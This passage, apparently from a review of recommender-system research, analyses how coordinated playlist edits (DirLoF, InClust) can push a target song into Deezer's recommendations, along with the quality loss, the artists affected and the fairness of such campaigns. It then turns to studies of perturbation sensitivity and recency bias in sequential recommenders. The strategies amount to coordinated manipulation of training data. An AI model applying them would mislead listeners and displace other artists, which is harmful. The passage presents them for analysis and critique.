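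These percentages make weak information look more useful than it is, because a collective with no information can still amplify the song by placing it at random. Random placement achieved 21% of DirLoF's amplification at 0.1% and 40% at 0.2%. At 1%, DirLoF's amplification is about 6 in the workshop version, so 30% of the full effect would be only 1.8, which is less than random placement achieved at 0.2%. A large collective with a poor sample might therefore do at least as well by choosing positions at random.

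Small collectives have the most to gain from DirLoF, but its need for information is an obstacle for them. At 0.1%, half of the full amplification is still about 8, more than twice the average for random placement. However, stream counts from one service are only a proxy for playlist frequencies on another, and a song with few streams may be in many playlists that nobody plays.

### Model settings and training time

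To test whether the strategy worked only with one exact configuration of the model, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner changed four hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. They halved the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, and halved the size of the training steps. They also increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the model's numbers towards zero.

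DirLoF's average amplification at 0.1% ranged from 16.1 to 27.9 across the original configuration and five alternatives, while random placement ranged from 0.2 to 3.4. The original configuration, which Bendada and colleagues had tuned for accuracy, gave 16.4, near the bottom of DirLoF's range. Stronger weight decay alone raised this to 26.3, and all four changes together raised it to 27.9. DirLoF beat random placement in every configuration, so its success does not depend on one choice of settings. However, all six configurations are versions of the same model trained on the same dataset, so they provide no evidence about other kinds of recommender.

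Training time made a larger difference. The table shows the average amplification at 0.1%, with standard deviations, after different numbers of epochs (full passes through the training data).

| Where the target goes | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 12 epochs | 16 epochs | 18 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the rarest song (DirLoF) | 0.02 (0.04) | 7.97 (5.86) | 9.88 (16.10) | 19.45 (12.82) | 25.79 (10.30) | 14.95 (6.00) | 16.38 (7.37) |
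| Random position | 4.10 (9.17) | 0.08 (0.17) | 2.17 (1.81) | 2.51 (4.82) | 4.23 (3.13) | 3.07 (4.85) | 3.36 (4.45) |

After one epoch, the target received one recommendation across five runs. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner interpret this as support for their working assumption. DirLoF relies on the model having learned which songs follow which contexts. After one epoch, the model has not yet learned this for rare contexts, because it has seen the example that follows a rare anchor only once, while common patterns have come up thousands of times.

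Random placement's high average amplification after one epoch, 4.10, comes entirely from one of the five runs. The standard deviation is about 2.24 times the average, and five values that cannot be negative can reach that ratio (√5) only if four of them are zero. One run must therefore have reached an amplification of about 20.5 and the other four zero.

The peak at twelve epochs may also be due to chance, since the drop from 25.8 to 15.0 by the sixteenth epoch is only about twice its standard error. Bendada and colleagues halved the training step size after every epoch. If Baumann and Mendler-Dünner kept that schedule, the first eight epochs account for more than 99% of the total step size, and the later ones could hardly change the model. DirLoF clearly fails in a barely trained model and works after several epochs, but the figures don't establish an ideal amount of training for the collective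 or a point after which the effect wears off.

### Why exact repeats cannot explain the result

Test playlists almost never end on one of the collective's anchors. By a general estimate, a collective of any size would gain little if the model recommended the target only after an exact repeat.

Suppose each member uses a different anchor, each anchor occurs in n of the N training playlists, and the average playlist has L songs. The training data then contain about N × L entries, and any one anchor accounts for n of them. If test playlists resemble training playlists and songs are spread evenly over positions, there is an n/(N × L) chance that the last visible song of a test playlist is that anchor.

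The collective has αN members and therefore αN anchors. The chance that the last visible song is any one of them is αN × n/(N × L), which simplifies to αn/L. This would be the target's success, S(α), if it entered the list after every exact repeat and never otherwise. Dividing by α gives the amplification:

Amplification from exact repeats = n / L

With L = 66, anchors that occur in five playlists would produce an amplification of 0.08, and anchors that occur only once would produce 0.015. The size of the collective cancels out, so recruiting more members would not increase the amplification. An amplification of 1 would require anchors that occur in 66 playlists. The measured 22.8 would require anchors that occur in about 1,500 playlists, and such anchors are not rare.

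This estimate of how much exact repeats can explain is on the high side, because it assumes that the target makes the list every time an anchor appears and that anchors are as common in the test playlists as in the training playlists. Songs with very low counts tend to be rarer in new data than their counts suggest, as the Good–Turing correction shows.

A looser rule doesn't explain the measured amplification either. If the model recommended the target whenever an anchor appeared anywhere in the visible part of the playlist, which averages 5.5 songs, the amplification would be 5.5 times as high, or n/12. For anchors in five playlists, that is about 0.4, less than a fiftieth of the measured value.

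Nearly all of the effect must therefore come from contexts that don't contain the anchors. A rare anchor is useful to the collective because it influences what the model learns, even though hardly any listener will ever reach it.

### How the position reaches other playlists

DirLoF and random placement add the target to the same number of playlists, and both use a random sample of members. The difference in their results must therefore come from the order of songs.

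Baumann and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a song's position can affect the Deezer model only through attention, because the model's starting embeddings ignore order. In their view, placing the target song changes how the model represents contexts, so that more of them score highly with the target, while the target's own embedding stays the same.

This conclusion is a little too strong for the model that Bendada and colleagues describe. Its second training stage adjusts the embeddings as well as the attention weights, using examples in which order matters, so the target's embedding could end up in a different place depending on which contexts came before it. The gap between DirLoF and random placement is an effect of order in either case, but we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from the attention weights and how much from the embeddings.

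It is also unclear which contexts the effect spreads to. They may resemble the anchors' contexts in musical style. Placing the target after a rare folk song might lead the model to recommend it after other obscure folk songs, where few established successors have high scores and the cut-off may be low. If the collective is drawn at random, the target would then appear in a few more recommendation lists in each of many styles.

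Alternatively, the model may learn to recommend the target after rare songs in general. The factorisation that produces the starting embeddings penalises large numbers, which tends to keep the embeddings of songs with little data small. The model might therefore represent contexts that end on unrelated rare songs similarly. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 170 of the 10,000 test playlists should have a visible part that ends on a song absent from the training data, and others will end on songs that appear there once or twice. Those playlists would be enough to account for the 46 lists at 0.02% and perhaps the 164 at 0.1%. To account for the 600 lists at 1%, the effect would have to extend well beyond the rarest songs.

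If style matters most, the lists that include the target should follow playlists that sound like the members' own, whether or not the last visible song is rare. They should mostly follow obscure songs, whatever the style, if rarity matters most. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report the total number of these lists but don't break it down by last song, so their results are compatible with both explanations.

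## Placing a song before a popular one, and what other songs lose

DirLoF works best for small collectives, and its amplification falls as they grow. For larger groups, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner designed InClust, short for indirectly targeting clusters of similar contexts. The members pool their playlists, find the song that appears in the most playlists, and put the target directly before that song in every playlist that contains it. They then set those playlists aside and repeat the process with the rest until they have used every playlist.

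InClust needs no outside information, because the members count only the songs in their own playlists. A random sample of playlists shows fairly accurately how often popular songs occur, though it is unreliable for rare ones. Among 980 playlists, a collective can expect about 39 with a song that occurs in 4% of all playlists and about ten with a song that occurs in 1%, so it will rarely confuse the two.

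### Why the target goes before the popular song

If a playlist contains A, B and then a popular song P, the model trains on an example in which P follows A, B. When a member inserts the target T before P, the model instead trains on T following A, B and on P following A, B, T, so T replaces P as the song to predict after A, B.

Different playlists reach P through different songs, but training has raised P's score in all of these contexts, so the context embeddings tend to point in a similar direction. Suppose four of these embeddings are (0.9, 0.3), (0.9, −0.3), (0.8, 0.5) and (0.8, −0.5). Each example pushes T's embedding in the direction of its context embedding. If the pushes are equally strong, T moves in the average direction, (0.85, 0), and its score rises in all four contexts. Four unrelated contexts at (0.9, 0.3), (−0.9, 0.3), (0.2, 0.9) and (−0.2, −0.9) would average only (0, 0.15),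 because most of the pushes cancel out.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner believe the model adjusts its context embeddings rather than T's embedding. If so, the examples should still reinforce each other, since similar contexts need similar adjustments.

### When concentration pays

Concentrating placements helps only because the recommendation list is cut off at the top K songs. Suppose a model ranks songs by how often they have followed a context, and every playlist in a group contains the same five contexts, so each member can choose among five places for T. In each context, the last song on the top-K list has 60 occurrences, so T needs 61 to replace it.

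| Members | Spread evenly over five contexts | All in one context |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 in each, on no list | 50 in one, on no list |
| 100 | 20 in each, on no list | 100 in one, on one list |
| 310 | 62 in each, on all five lists | 310 in one, on one list |

With 100 members, T misses the cut-off in every context if they spread out, but makes one list if they all choose the same context. Fifty members are too few for either approach, and 310 waste most of their insertions if they all choose the same context. Choosing the same context therefore helps a group that can pass the cut-off in some contexts but not all. InClust moves from one popular song to the next, so a larger collective can add new clusters of contexts instead of using every insertion on the first.

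Baumann and Mendler-Dünner explain the advantage in general terms. A collective with a share α of all playlists also holds a share α of a context's occurrences. If all its members target that context, T can follow up to a share α of its occurrences. If they instead place T at random among L positions, the share is L times smaller. For playlists of 66 songs, that is a 66-fold difference. The real advantage will differ because the model compares embeddings rather than counting exact contexts.

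Popular contexts also have many established successors. A 0.1% collective holds about 0.1% of P's occurrences, so after its edits T follows these contexts only about a thousandth as often as P does. For a 2% collective, T follows them about a fiftieth as often. T only has to outrank the last song on a list that averages 71 places, but it still needs far more support than it would after a song that occurs in five playlists.

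### Results by size of collective

InClust had little effect below 0.1% of playlists, or roughly 1,000 of the million. Above that, its amplification rose with the size of the collective, but more and more slowly, reaching about 10 near 2%. At that point, the model recommended the target song for about 2,000 of the 10,000 test playlists, compared with about 360 for an ordinary song of the same frequency.

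DirLoF's amplification instead falls as the collective grows, and had already dropped to 10.7 at 0.2% of playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report that InClust overtakes it in larger collectives. Since InClust only reached 10 near 2%, the crossover must lie between 0.2% and 2%, or about 2,000 to 20,000 playlists.

With InClust, unlike DirLoF, each edited playlist gains more recommendations as the collective grows, at least up to 2%. Random placement also improved with size, so a larger group can have some effect just by agreeing on a song.

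### The test with three anchors

To see what InClust does inside the model, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner restricted it to three anchors, the songs that occurred most often in the collective's playlists. Members placed the target song directly before these anchors in one version and at random positions in the same playlists in the other. They left playlists without an anchor unchanged.

The target therefore appeared alongside the same songs in both versions. Matrix factorisation ignores order, so each song's starting embedding was also the same in both. Any systematic difference in the results had to come from the target's position.

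The researchers then used a collective of 1.1% and compared the scores in the targeted contexts with those from a model trained on unedited data. The target typically scored high enough for the top 50 when it was placed before the anchors, but generally not when it was placed randomly in the same playlists. The anchors' scores stayed about the same in both versions.

The anchors probably kept their scores because a 1.1% collective changes only about one in ninety of the model's training examples for when to recommend an anchor, and the anchor still follows soon after the target in the edited playlists. But when the target enters a top 50, it pushes out another song, usually the one in fiftieth place rather than the popular anchor.

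Those contexts were part of the training data, so high scores there could reflect memorisation. A second test used playlists the model had not seen. InClust beat random placement with one, two and three anchors, and the results showed that a single target can compete in several clusters of contexts at once. This is some evidence against the idea that one embedding can serve only one kind of context, though three popular songs are a much easier case than thousands of unrelated rare ones.

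### Combining the two strategies

The hybrid strategy uses InClust while some song appears at least ten times in the collective's remaining playlists, then DirLoF for the rest. Even the most frequent track in the dataset, with about 45,000 occurrences, should appear only about nine times in a collective of 200 playlists. A collective that size would therefore use DirLoF for almost all its playlists.

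At 1%, the hybrid used 157 popular anchors and 2,784 rare ones on average. DirLoF uses each rare anchor only once, so about 2,800 of the collective's roughly 10,000 playlists used DirLoF. The other 7,100 or so used InClust, with about 45 insertions before each popular anchor. Raising the minimum of ten would move more playlists to DirLoF.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured most of the side effects using this hybrid. Those results reflect a mixture of the two strategies, and the harm from each may differ.

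### What the platform loses

The researchers compared models trained on edited and unedited playlists using three measures of quality. R-precision is the share of the hidden songs that the model recommends, with some credit for other songs by the right artists. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit for relevant songs near the top of the list. The third measure counts how many batches of ten suggestions a listener must go through before finding a relevant song.

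All three barely changed. According to the preprint, NDCG fell by less than 0.0008 even for a collective with more than 3% of the training data. NDCG was about 0.35 in a related test on members' playlists, so the loss is roughly 0.2% of the score.

For comparison, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated a more harmful campaign. It gets the target onto just as many lists, but each time the target replaces the first relevant song and the rest of the list stays the same. The preprint reports that this lowers NDCG about 15 times as much as the actual campaign. The conference paper instead reports that the actual loss corresponds to the target replacing a relevant song in less than 15% of cases.

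The paper gives this figure for collectives with more than 3% of the playlists, but the experiments it describes stop at 2%. Baumann (2025) repeats both the claim and the 2% limit in his doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. The preprint also gives an NDCG figure for a collective above 3%, although the experiments it describes stop at 2% too. The general finding of a small average loss doesn't depend on either figure.

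The 15% figure is a ratio of two losses, not a direct count of relevant songs that disappeared. The simulated campaign always removes the highest-ranked relevant song, which causes the largest loss. Under the usual NDCG weights, a relevant song in place 71 counts for about a sixth as much as one in first place. If the comparison uses NDCG, the target could have displaced relevant songs near the bottom of the list much more often than 15% of the time.

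The small loss is unsurprising because a new entry in a top-K list pushes out the last song, which is the model's weakest suggestion. In the test on members' playlists, R-precision was 0.28, so even a randomly chosen suggestion would usually be irrelevant. The simulated campaign is useful as an extreme case, but replacing a random song would have been a fairer comparison.

When Baumann and Mendler-Dünner counted every recommendation of the target as relevant, the quality scores rose above those of the unedited model. In the conference paper, they infer that a campaign for a relevant song could be a net gain in more than 85% of cases. But this depends on listeners wanting to hear the song, and the experiment contains no evidence that they did, because the target was new to the data and was added to a random set of playlists.

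### Which songs lose their places

The number of recommendations is fixed, so whenever the target song gains one, another song loses one. For a 1% collective, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner grouped songs by their training frequency and found that songs at all levels of popularity seemed to lose recommendations. No other song changed nearly as much as the target. They conclude in the preprint that other artists share the losses evenly.

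They also report average changes for three groups of songs.

| Songs | Number of songs | Average recommendations without edits | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare anchors | 2,784 | 0.09 | −0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Popular anchors | 157 | 360.94 | +2.68 ± 3.74 |
| All others | 2,246,756 | 0.29 | −0.00 ± 0.00 |

The popular anchors may have gained slightly, but the margin of error includes no change. The last row can't show which songs lost recommendations to the target. With an amplification of 10, a 1% collective would gain the target about 1,000 recommendations. If all of them came from the 2.2 million other songs, the average loss would be 0.0004 recommendations per song, which rounds to zero. The average would be the same if a single song had lost all 1,000.

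The comparison by popularity is more informative and makes such an extreme case unlikely, but losses could still be concentrated in one style of music, or on one artist with several affected songs. The songs most at risk should be those just above the cut-off in the contexts that the collective targets. For example, a moderately popular song that often takes one of the last places in the list just before a particular hit is played could lose many recommendations, while similarly popular songs in other genres lose none. An average over all songs of similar popularity would hide this.

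Quality scores have the same limitation. If the target replaced irrelevant songs on 500 lists, NDCG would change in the same way whether those songs came from 500 artists or from one. Elsewhere in his thesis, Baumann warns that aggregate evaluations can overlook disadvantaged people. To apply that concern here, researchers would have to count each artist's losses across repeated training runs.

Repetition matters because retraining alone changes many recommendations. When Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compared the top 50 songs from models trained under different strategies, about 80% stayed the same. About ten songs per list differed, and the target can account for only one of them. They attribute the variation mainly to the general instability of top-K lists. A displaced artist would have trouble telling the effect of a campaign from that of an ordinary model update.

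### What participants notice

Each member gets one extra song in a playlist, which they may or may not enjoy. In the test with three anchors, the researchers also checked whether members' recommendations got worse. They gave the model the part of each edited playlist before the target and compared its suggestions with the member's own songs after the target.

| Training data | NDCG | R-precision | Batches of ten to a relevant song |
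|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Target at random positions | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| Target before popular songs | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.42 |

The differences in the last column are within the reported margin of 0.1, so the scores show no clear harm to members from either strategy. Because the model had already trained on these playlists, the test shows that the edits didn't stop it from reproducing familiar sequences. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would serve members when they start a new playlist.

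Listeners outside the collective receive most of the additional recommendations. A collective of 2% puts the target song on about a fifth of test lists, and on a real service, almost all of the people with similar playlists would have had no part in the decision to promote it. Each of them would get at most one unwanted suggestion on a long list. An offline test can't measure whether they skip the song, dislike it or become fans.

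### Fan campaign or manipulation

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that collective action can be effective without necessarily being adversarial. They contrast small edits by real users with the fake profiles of typical poisoning attacks. They also note that Spotify already sells exposure through promotional tools such as Marquee and Discovery Mode. They describe these tools as a new form of payola (paying for airplay) and object that the tools are costly and not open to every artist.

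*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) gives theoretical support for the benign view. It models a platform that learns from a table of users' ratings but can retain only the strongest patterns. If a minority likes niche items, its preferences may be too weak a pattern to retain, and the platform recommends popular items to these users instead. Members of the majority can correct this by rating a niche item higher than they think it deserves.

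The increase has to be large enough for the platform to detect the minority's taste, but small enough that the platform doesn't mistake the participants for members of the minority. When both conditions hold, some minority users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform also benefits, whether it values accurate recommendations or engagement. The engagement result follows almost directly from the definitions, because engagement in the model is the sum of all ratings, including the inflated ones.

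Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model to choose two of four young-adult books for each user and then simulated a campaign for ten niche books. Before the campaign, when the alternatives included popular authors' books, the model recommended Allan Stratton's book to 9.5% of the test users who had shelved it. Afterwards, it recommended the book to at least 90% of them. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

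This campaign differs from the Deezer experiments in two ways. It involved 80% of the users whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books, so it provides little evidence about small groups. More importantly, Fedorova and colleagues measured whether the books reached readers who wanted them, whereas Baumann and Mendler-Dünner count every list that includes the target, even if the listener would never choose the song. The Goodreads results therefore show that a campaign can correct a recommender's neglect of niche tastes, but not that the playlist campaigns did so.

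Fedorova and colleagues suggest that their theory helps explain the Deezer results if a song's position acts as a kind of rating. But their table of ratings has no order, so it can't explain why the same song in the same playlists succeeds before an anchor and fails at random positions.

In a survey of 100 platform users by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. The researchers leave open when bots, which have the same aim, would significantly affect users' welfare.

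Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's warning about famous artists and owners of many playlists applies especially to InClust. Its amplification grows with the size of the collective up to 2%, so it most helps whoever can mobilise the most playlists. A star is more likely to manage this than an unknown musician, and a star's new single would be just as new to the training data as the target song in the experiments. Small groups can rely on DirLoF, but they would compete with larger campaigns for the same limited places in recommendations.

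Other songs would also lose the same places whether one person or 10,000 fans made the 10,000 edits, and the limit of one edit per playlist doesn't show that anyone likes the added song. The evidence supports the claim that such a campaign can succeed with little average loss of quality. Whether it is fair depends on who organises it, whether listeners want the song, and which artists lose exposure. The experiments don't establish any of these.

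## Changing a single interaction: which places in a sequence matter

When Baumann and Mendler-Dünner retrained the Deezer model, far more of each list changed than the promoted song could account for. An earlier experiment produced such changes with a single edit. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) trained sequential recommenders twice, changing one interaction of one user before the second run. Every user's recommendation list changed, including those of users unconnected to the edit.

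An interaction here is one song play on Last.fm, one Foursquare check-in, one Wikipedia edit or one Reddit post. In each trial, the researchers deleted one interaction, inserted one, or swapped the item in one for another. They trained one model on the original data and one on the changed data, using the same random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Any difference between the two models' recommendation lists therefore came from that one change.

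The experiments covered four models. LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary. JODIE uses two linked recurrent networks, one for users and one for items. LatentCross, which YouTube has used, is a recurrent model that also uses information such as the time between interactions. TiSASRec uses attention and accounts for time intervals.

### Comparing two lists

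Suppose a model recommends A, B, C before the edit and B, A, D after it. Jaccard similarity divides the number of items the two lists share by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5. For lists of ten, one replaced item gives 9/11, or 0.82, and five replaced items give 5/15, or 0.33.

Jaccard similarity ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes it into account by comparing the lists at every depth, from the first item alone to the whole list:

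RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (items shared in the first d places) / d

The sum runs over all depths d, and p sets how quickly the weights decline with depth. In the example, the lists have different first items, but they share both of their top two items and two of their top three. With p = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the weighted average is (0 + 0.9 + 0.54) / 2.71 = 0.53. If the second list were A, B, D instead, the average would be 0.90, but the Jaccard similarity would still be 0.5.

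I divided by the sum of the weights because the original formula gives identical short lists a score below 1. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues introduced this correction in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023). It makes practically no difference for lists that cover a whole catalogue.

Oh and colleagues use "rank list sensitivity" for the average similarity of the lists over all test cases, although a high value means the lists hardly changed. After a random deletion, the average overlap was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95, and sometimes below 0.6. For comparison, they put the overlap of two randomly shuffled lists at about 0.5.

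That baseline doesn't fit the p of 0.9 that they recommend. Two random orderings of N items share, on average, a fraction d/N of their first d items. With p = 0.9, most of the weight is on the first ten depths, so the overlap would be about 10/N, or roughly 0.01 or less for these catalogues. Weighting all depths equally gives 0.5. If the experiments used equal weights, much of the reported change could be far down the list, where no user would see it. However, the researchers found similar drops in the Jaccard similarity of the top ten, so the visible part of the lists changed too.

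Accuracy hardly changed. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For LSTM, it fell from 0.8250 to 0.8241 after a deletion. Across all four models, the share of tests with the right answer in the top ten changed by at most 0.0032. A service that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss that its users are getting different recommendations.

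### How one edit reaches every list

Oh and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is that changes compound during training. A model processes its data in batches and adjusts its internal numbers after each one. The edit alters one adjustment, so the model starts the next batch with slightly different numbers and adjusts them differently too. The effect continues through every later batch, for up to 50 passes through the data.

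The second reason is that training pushes the right answer to the top but does little to fix the order of the other items. Suppose the right answer scores 3.0 and two other songs score 1.751 and 1.749. A shift of 0.003 in one of those two scores can reverse their order. If the list's cut-off falls between them, one song replaces the other. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) treats such near-ties as ambiguous instead of forcing the items into one order.

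Accuracy may be so steady because a training example changes the model more when the right answer's score is too low, which tends to bring that score back to a similar level in both models. This correction doesn't apply to two songs that are both wrong answers in a given context.

The fifth of users with the least accurate predictions also had less stable top-ten lists than the fifth with the most accurate predictions. A likely explanation is that more songs have nearly equal scores for these users, with none clearly ahead.

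### Early and late changes

To see whether position matters, Oh and colleagues changed a random user's first or last interaction, or one picked at random from the whole training set. The table shows the average overlap after a deletion in the Foursquare data. Lower values mean the lists changed more.

| Model | First interaction | Random interaction | Last interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.788 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
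| TiSASRec | 0.878 | 0.912 | 0.852 |
| JODIE | 0.821 | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| LatentCross | 0.856 | 0.934 | 0.961 |

Early changes clearly had the largest effect on LatentCross in all four datasets. The pattern was even stronger for insertions on Foursquare, with an overlap of 0.740 for the first place and 0.964 for the last. Late changes had more effect on TiSASRec, both for deletions and for replacements (0.855 for the last place and 0.889 for the first with replacements). Position made almost no difference to LSTM.

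The explanation for LatentCross is that some sequential recommenders train on interactions in the order they happened, so an early interaction falls into an early batch and affects every later adjustment. LSTM and TiSASRec use at most 50 interactions per user, which limits how far an early change can spread. The study doesn't explain why TiSASRec responds most to late changes. The averages in the table come from only three runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

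"Early" therefore means something different here than in the Deezer experiments, where a song's position sets its context. An early interaction can disturb LatentCross simply because the model trains on it sooner. This effect gives a musician no reason to put a song near the start of a playlist.

The researchers' method, CASPER, uses this cascade to find more disruptive edits. It links each interaction to the same user's next interaction and to the next interaction any user has with the same item. It then changes the interaction that connects to the most later interactions through chains of these links. Deleting that interaction reduced the overlap for LatentCross to 0.666, compared with 0.934 for a random deletion.

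When CASPER replaced an item instead, the choice of new item mattered for two models. JODIE's overlap was 0.669 with a random item, 0.611 with the most popular one and 0.523 with the least popular. LatentCross's was 0.607, 0.544 and 0.519. For LSTM and TiSASRec, the overlaps for the three choices differed by about 0.01 or less. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unpopular item changes the user's embedding and the model's other numbers the most because it is so unlike the rest of the user's history.

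This is some evidence that rare items have unusual influence on training, but "rare" meant something different in these datasets, which had nothing like the long tail of the Spotify data. Their catalogues had only 953 to 5,597 items, and the average item occurred about 34 times in the Foursquare data and almost 1,300 times in the Last.fm data. The experiment also measured how much all the recommendation lists changed, and it doesn't show that the unpopular item itself appeared on more of them.

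### Removing the start, the middle or the end

Betello and colleagues made a much larger change, removing up to ten items from the start, middle or end of every user's training sequence. They then tested the models on the same held-out items as before. They used film ratings from MovieLens and Foursquare check-ins from New York and Tokyo. Their two models were GRU4Rec, a recurrent model, and SASRec, the attention model that Kang and McAuley introduced.

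The table shows two of their comparisons. NDCG again measures accuracy, and the Jaccard similarity compares the top 20 items with those of a model trained on complete sequences. In the first row, only the random seed changed.

| Change | NDCG, SASRec on MovieLens 1M | Jaccard | NDCG, GRU4Rec on New York | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed only | differs by 0.5% | 0.569 | differs by 0.1% | 0.083 |
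| Ten items removed from the start | −0.07% | 0.368 | −0.94% | 0.075 |
| Ten removed from the middle | −0.73% | 0.356 | −0.44% | 0.074 |
| Ten removed from the end | −56.0% | 0.106 | −7.39% | 0.062 |

Removing about 6% of the interactions in MovieLens 1M barely changed SASRec's accuracy when they came from the start of users' sequences, but cut it by more than half when they came from the end. Even then, the share of users whose top 20 contained the right answer fell by only about 15%, so most of the loss came from right answers that stayed on the list but ranked lower.

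The new-seed row shows how much the lists change from retraining alone. A Jaccard similarity of 0.083 means that two top-20 lists share only about three items. GRU4Rec's lists for New York differed that much even when the data was unchanged, and removing items from the start made them only slightly less alike, so we can learn little about the removed items from that result. The comparison is more useful on MovieLens 1M, where a new seed left 14 or 15 of the 20 items in common, removing the first ten interactions left about 11, and removing the last ten left about four.

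These results seem to contradict the finding that early edits disturb LatentCross most. Betello and colleagues point out that they shortened every user's sequence instead of editing one interaction in the whole dataset. Removing everyone's latest items takes away the training examples closest in time to the test. Editing one early interaction leaves nearly all the useful information in place but slightly changes the course of training.

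Removing late items reduced SASRec's accuracy much less on Foursquare than on MovieLens, which the researchers attribute to longer histories and larger catalogues. Another possible reason is that order matters little in Foursquare data. In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) trained SASRec and GRU4Rec on 15 datasets, then shuffled users' histories before generating recommendations. On Foursquare, SASRec's NDCG fell by 5%, and GRU4Rec recommended the same ten items whatever the order.

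The results were very different on two music datasets. On 30Music, which records listening histories, shuffling reduced NDCG by 92% for SASRec and 96% for GRU4Rec. On Zvuk, it fell by 70% and 82%. Foursquare is therefore a poor guide to how much position matters in music, yet it was the only dataset used to compare first and last interactions across the four models. Listening histories also differ from playlists. People often play albums in order, which may account for much of the structure in these histories.

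### Why the latest item counts so much

Many sequential recommenders rely heavily on the latest items in a user's history, a tendency called recency bias. *Measuring Recency Bias In Sequential Recommendation Systems* (Oh and Cho, 2024) measures it by counting how often the last item a user chose reappears in the model's top ten recommendations. For SASRec, this happened in at least 98% of cases on three Amazon purchase datasets and in 75% on MovieLens 1M. For GRU4Rec, the rate was between 1% and 22% on the Amazon datasets and 46% on MovieLens.

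This repetition wastes a place near the top of the list. When Oh and Cho barred the last item from SASRec's recommendations for sports products, NDCG for the top five rose by 43%. The share of lists with the right answer in the top ten rose from 4.85% to 5.11%. In those additional cases, the right answer had been in 11th place, and removing one item moved it up to tenth without changing its score.

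This count is only indirect evidence, because a model can rank the last item highly without basing its other recommendations on it. Kozaki, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance*, tested the last item's influence more directly by keeping it in place and shuffling everything before it. On sparse datasets, SASRec's accuracy changed little, but it dropped sharply when they shuffled the last item too. On the denser MovieLens data, shuffling the earlier items lowered accuracy somewhat, though much less than shuffling the whole sequence.

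They trace this to the direct link in a Transformer, which adds each item's own vector to the output of attention. SASRec predicts from the last position, where the link adds the last item's vector. Suppose attention collects a contribution of 0.8 from the earlier items and 0.2 from the last one. If the direct link adds another 5 from the last item, the earlier items' share falls from 80% to 0.8/6, or about 13%.

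On a dataset of toy purchases, other items contributed 77% of the output of attention, averaged over positions and layers, but only 12% after the model added the direct link. On Zvuk, their share fell from 94% to 27%. The share also fell at the positions just before the last one, so the last item has special influence because the model predicts from its position.

Kozaki and colleagues then weakened the direct link in trained models. The last item appeared at the top of the recommendations less often, but accuracy fell too. They think the training data and the training goal may also contribute to recency bias.

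These findings support DirLoF's assumption that the song just before the target can stand in for the whole context. However, none of these studies tested Deezer's model, and the bias is much smaller in GRU4Rec, so the assumption won't hold equally well for every recommender.

### Which places supply the right answers

How often a song serves as a right answer in training also depends on its place in the sequence and on how developers split the sequences. Besides prefix splitting, Dang and colleagues describe suffix splitting, which turns [1, 2, 3, 4] into [3, 4], [2, 3, 4] and the full sequence. A sliding window of three items turns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into [1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4] and [3, 4, 5]. The table shows how many times each place in a five-item sequence supplies the right answer, depending on the splitting method and on whether the model learns to predict only the last item of each piece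 or every item after the first.

| Training data | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence, predict last item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole sequence, predict every later item | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefixes, predict last item | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefixes, predict every later item | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Suffixes, predict last item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Windows of three, predict last item | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
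| All unbroken runs of items, predict last item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An item in second place can therefore be the right answer four times or never. Dang and colleagues tested SASRec on Amazon beauty products with two loss functions. With one of them, it scored an NDCG of 0.032 when it learned to predict only the last item of each whole sequence. Prefix splitting raised the score to 0.057, and so did predicting every later item without splitting, which uses each place as the right answer just as often. Suffix splitting lowered the score to 0.027. It creates as many pieces as prefix splitting, but they all have the same right answer.

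Lee, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found even larger differences in *Sequential Data Augmentation for Generative Recommendation*. On MovieLens 1M, SASRec's NDCG was 0.014 when it learned to predict only the last item, 0.119 when it learned from every place after the first, and 0.102 when the training data included all unbroken runs of items. The third method includes every example from the second and many more, but the extra examples did not help.

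Their theoretical analysis explains the trade-off. Let δ_k be the distance between the distribution of items in place k and the distribution of the items that users choose next. For sequences of n items, U users and a catalogue of I items, they derive limits on how far the right answers in training can differ from those future choices. Leaving out constant factors, the limits are:

Last item only: δ_n + I × √(log I / U)

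Every item after the first: average of δ_k + I × √(log I / (nU))

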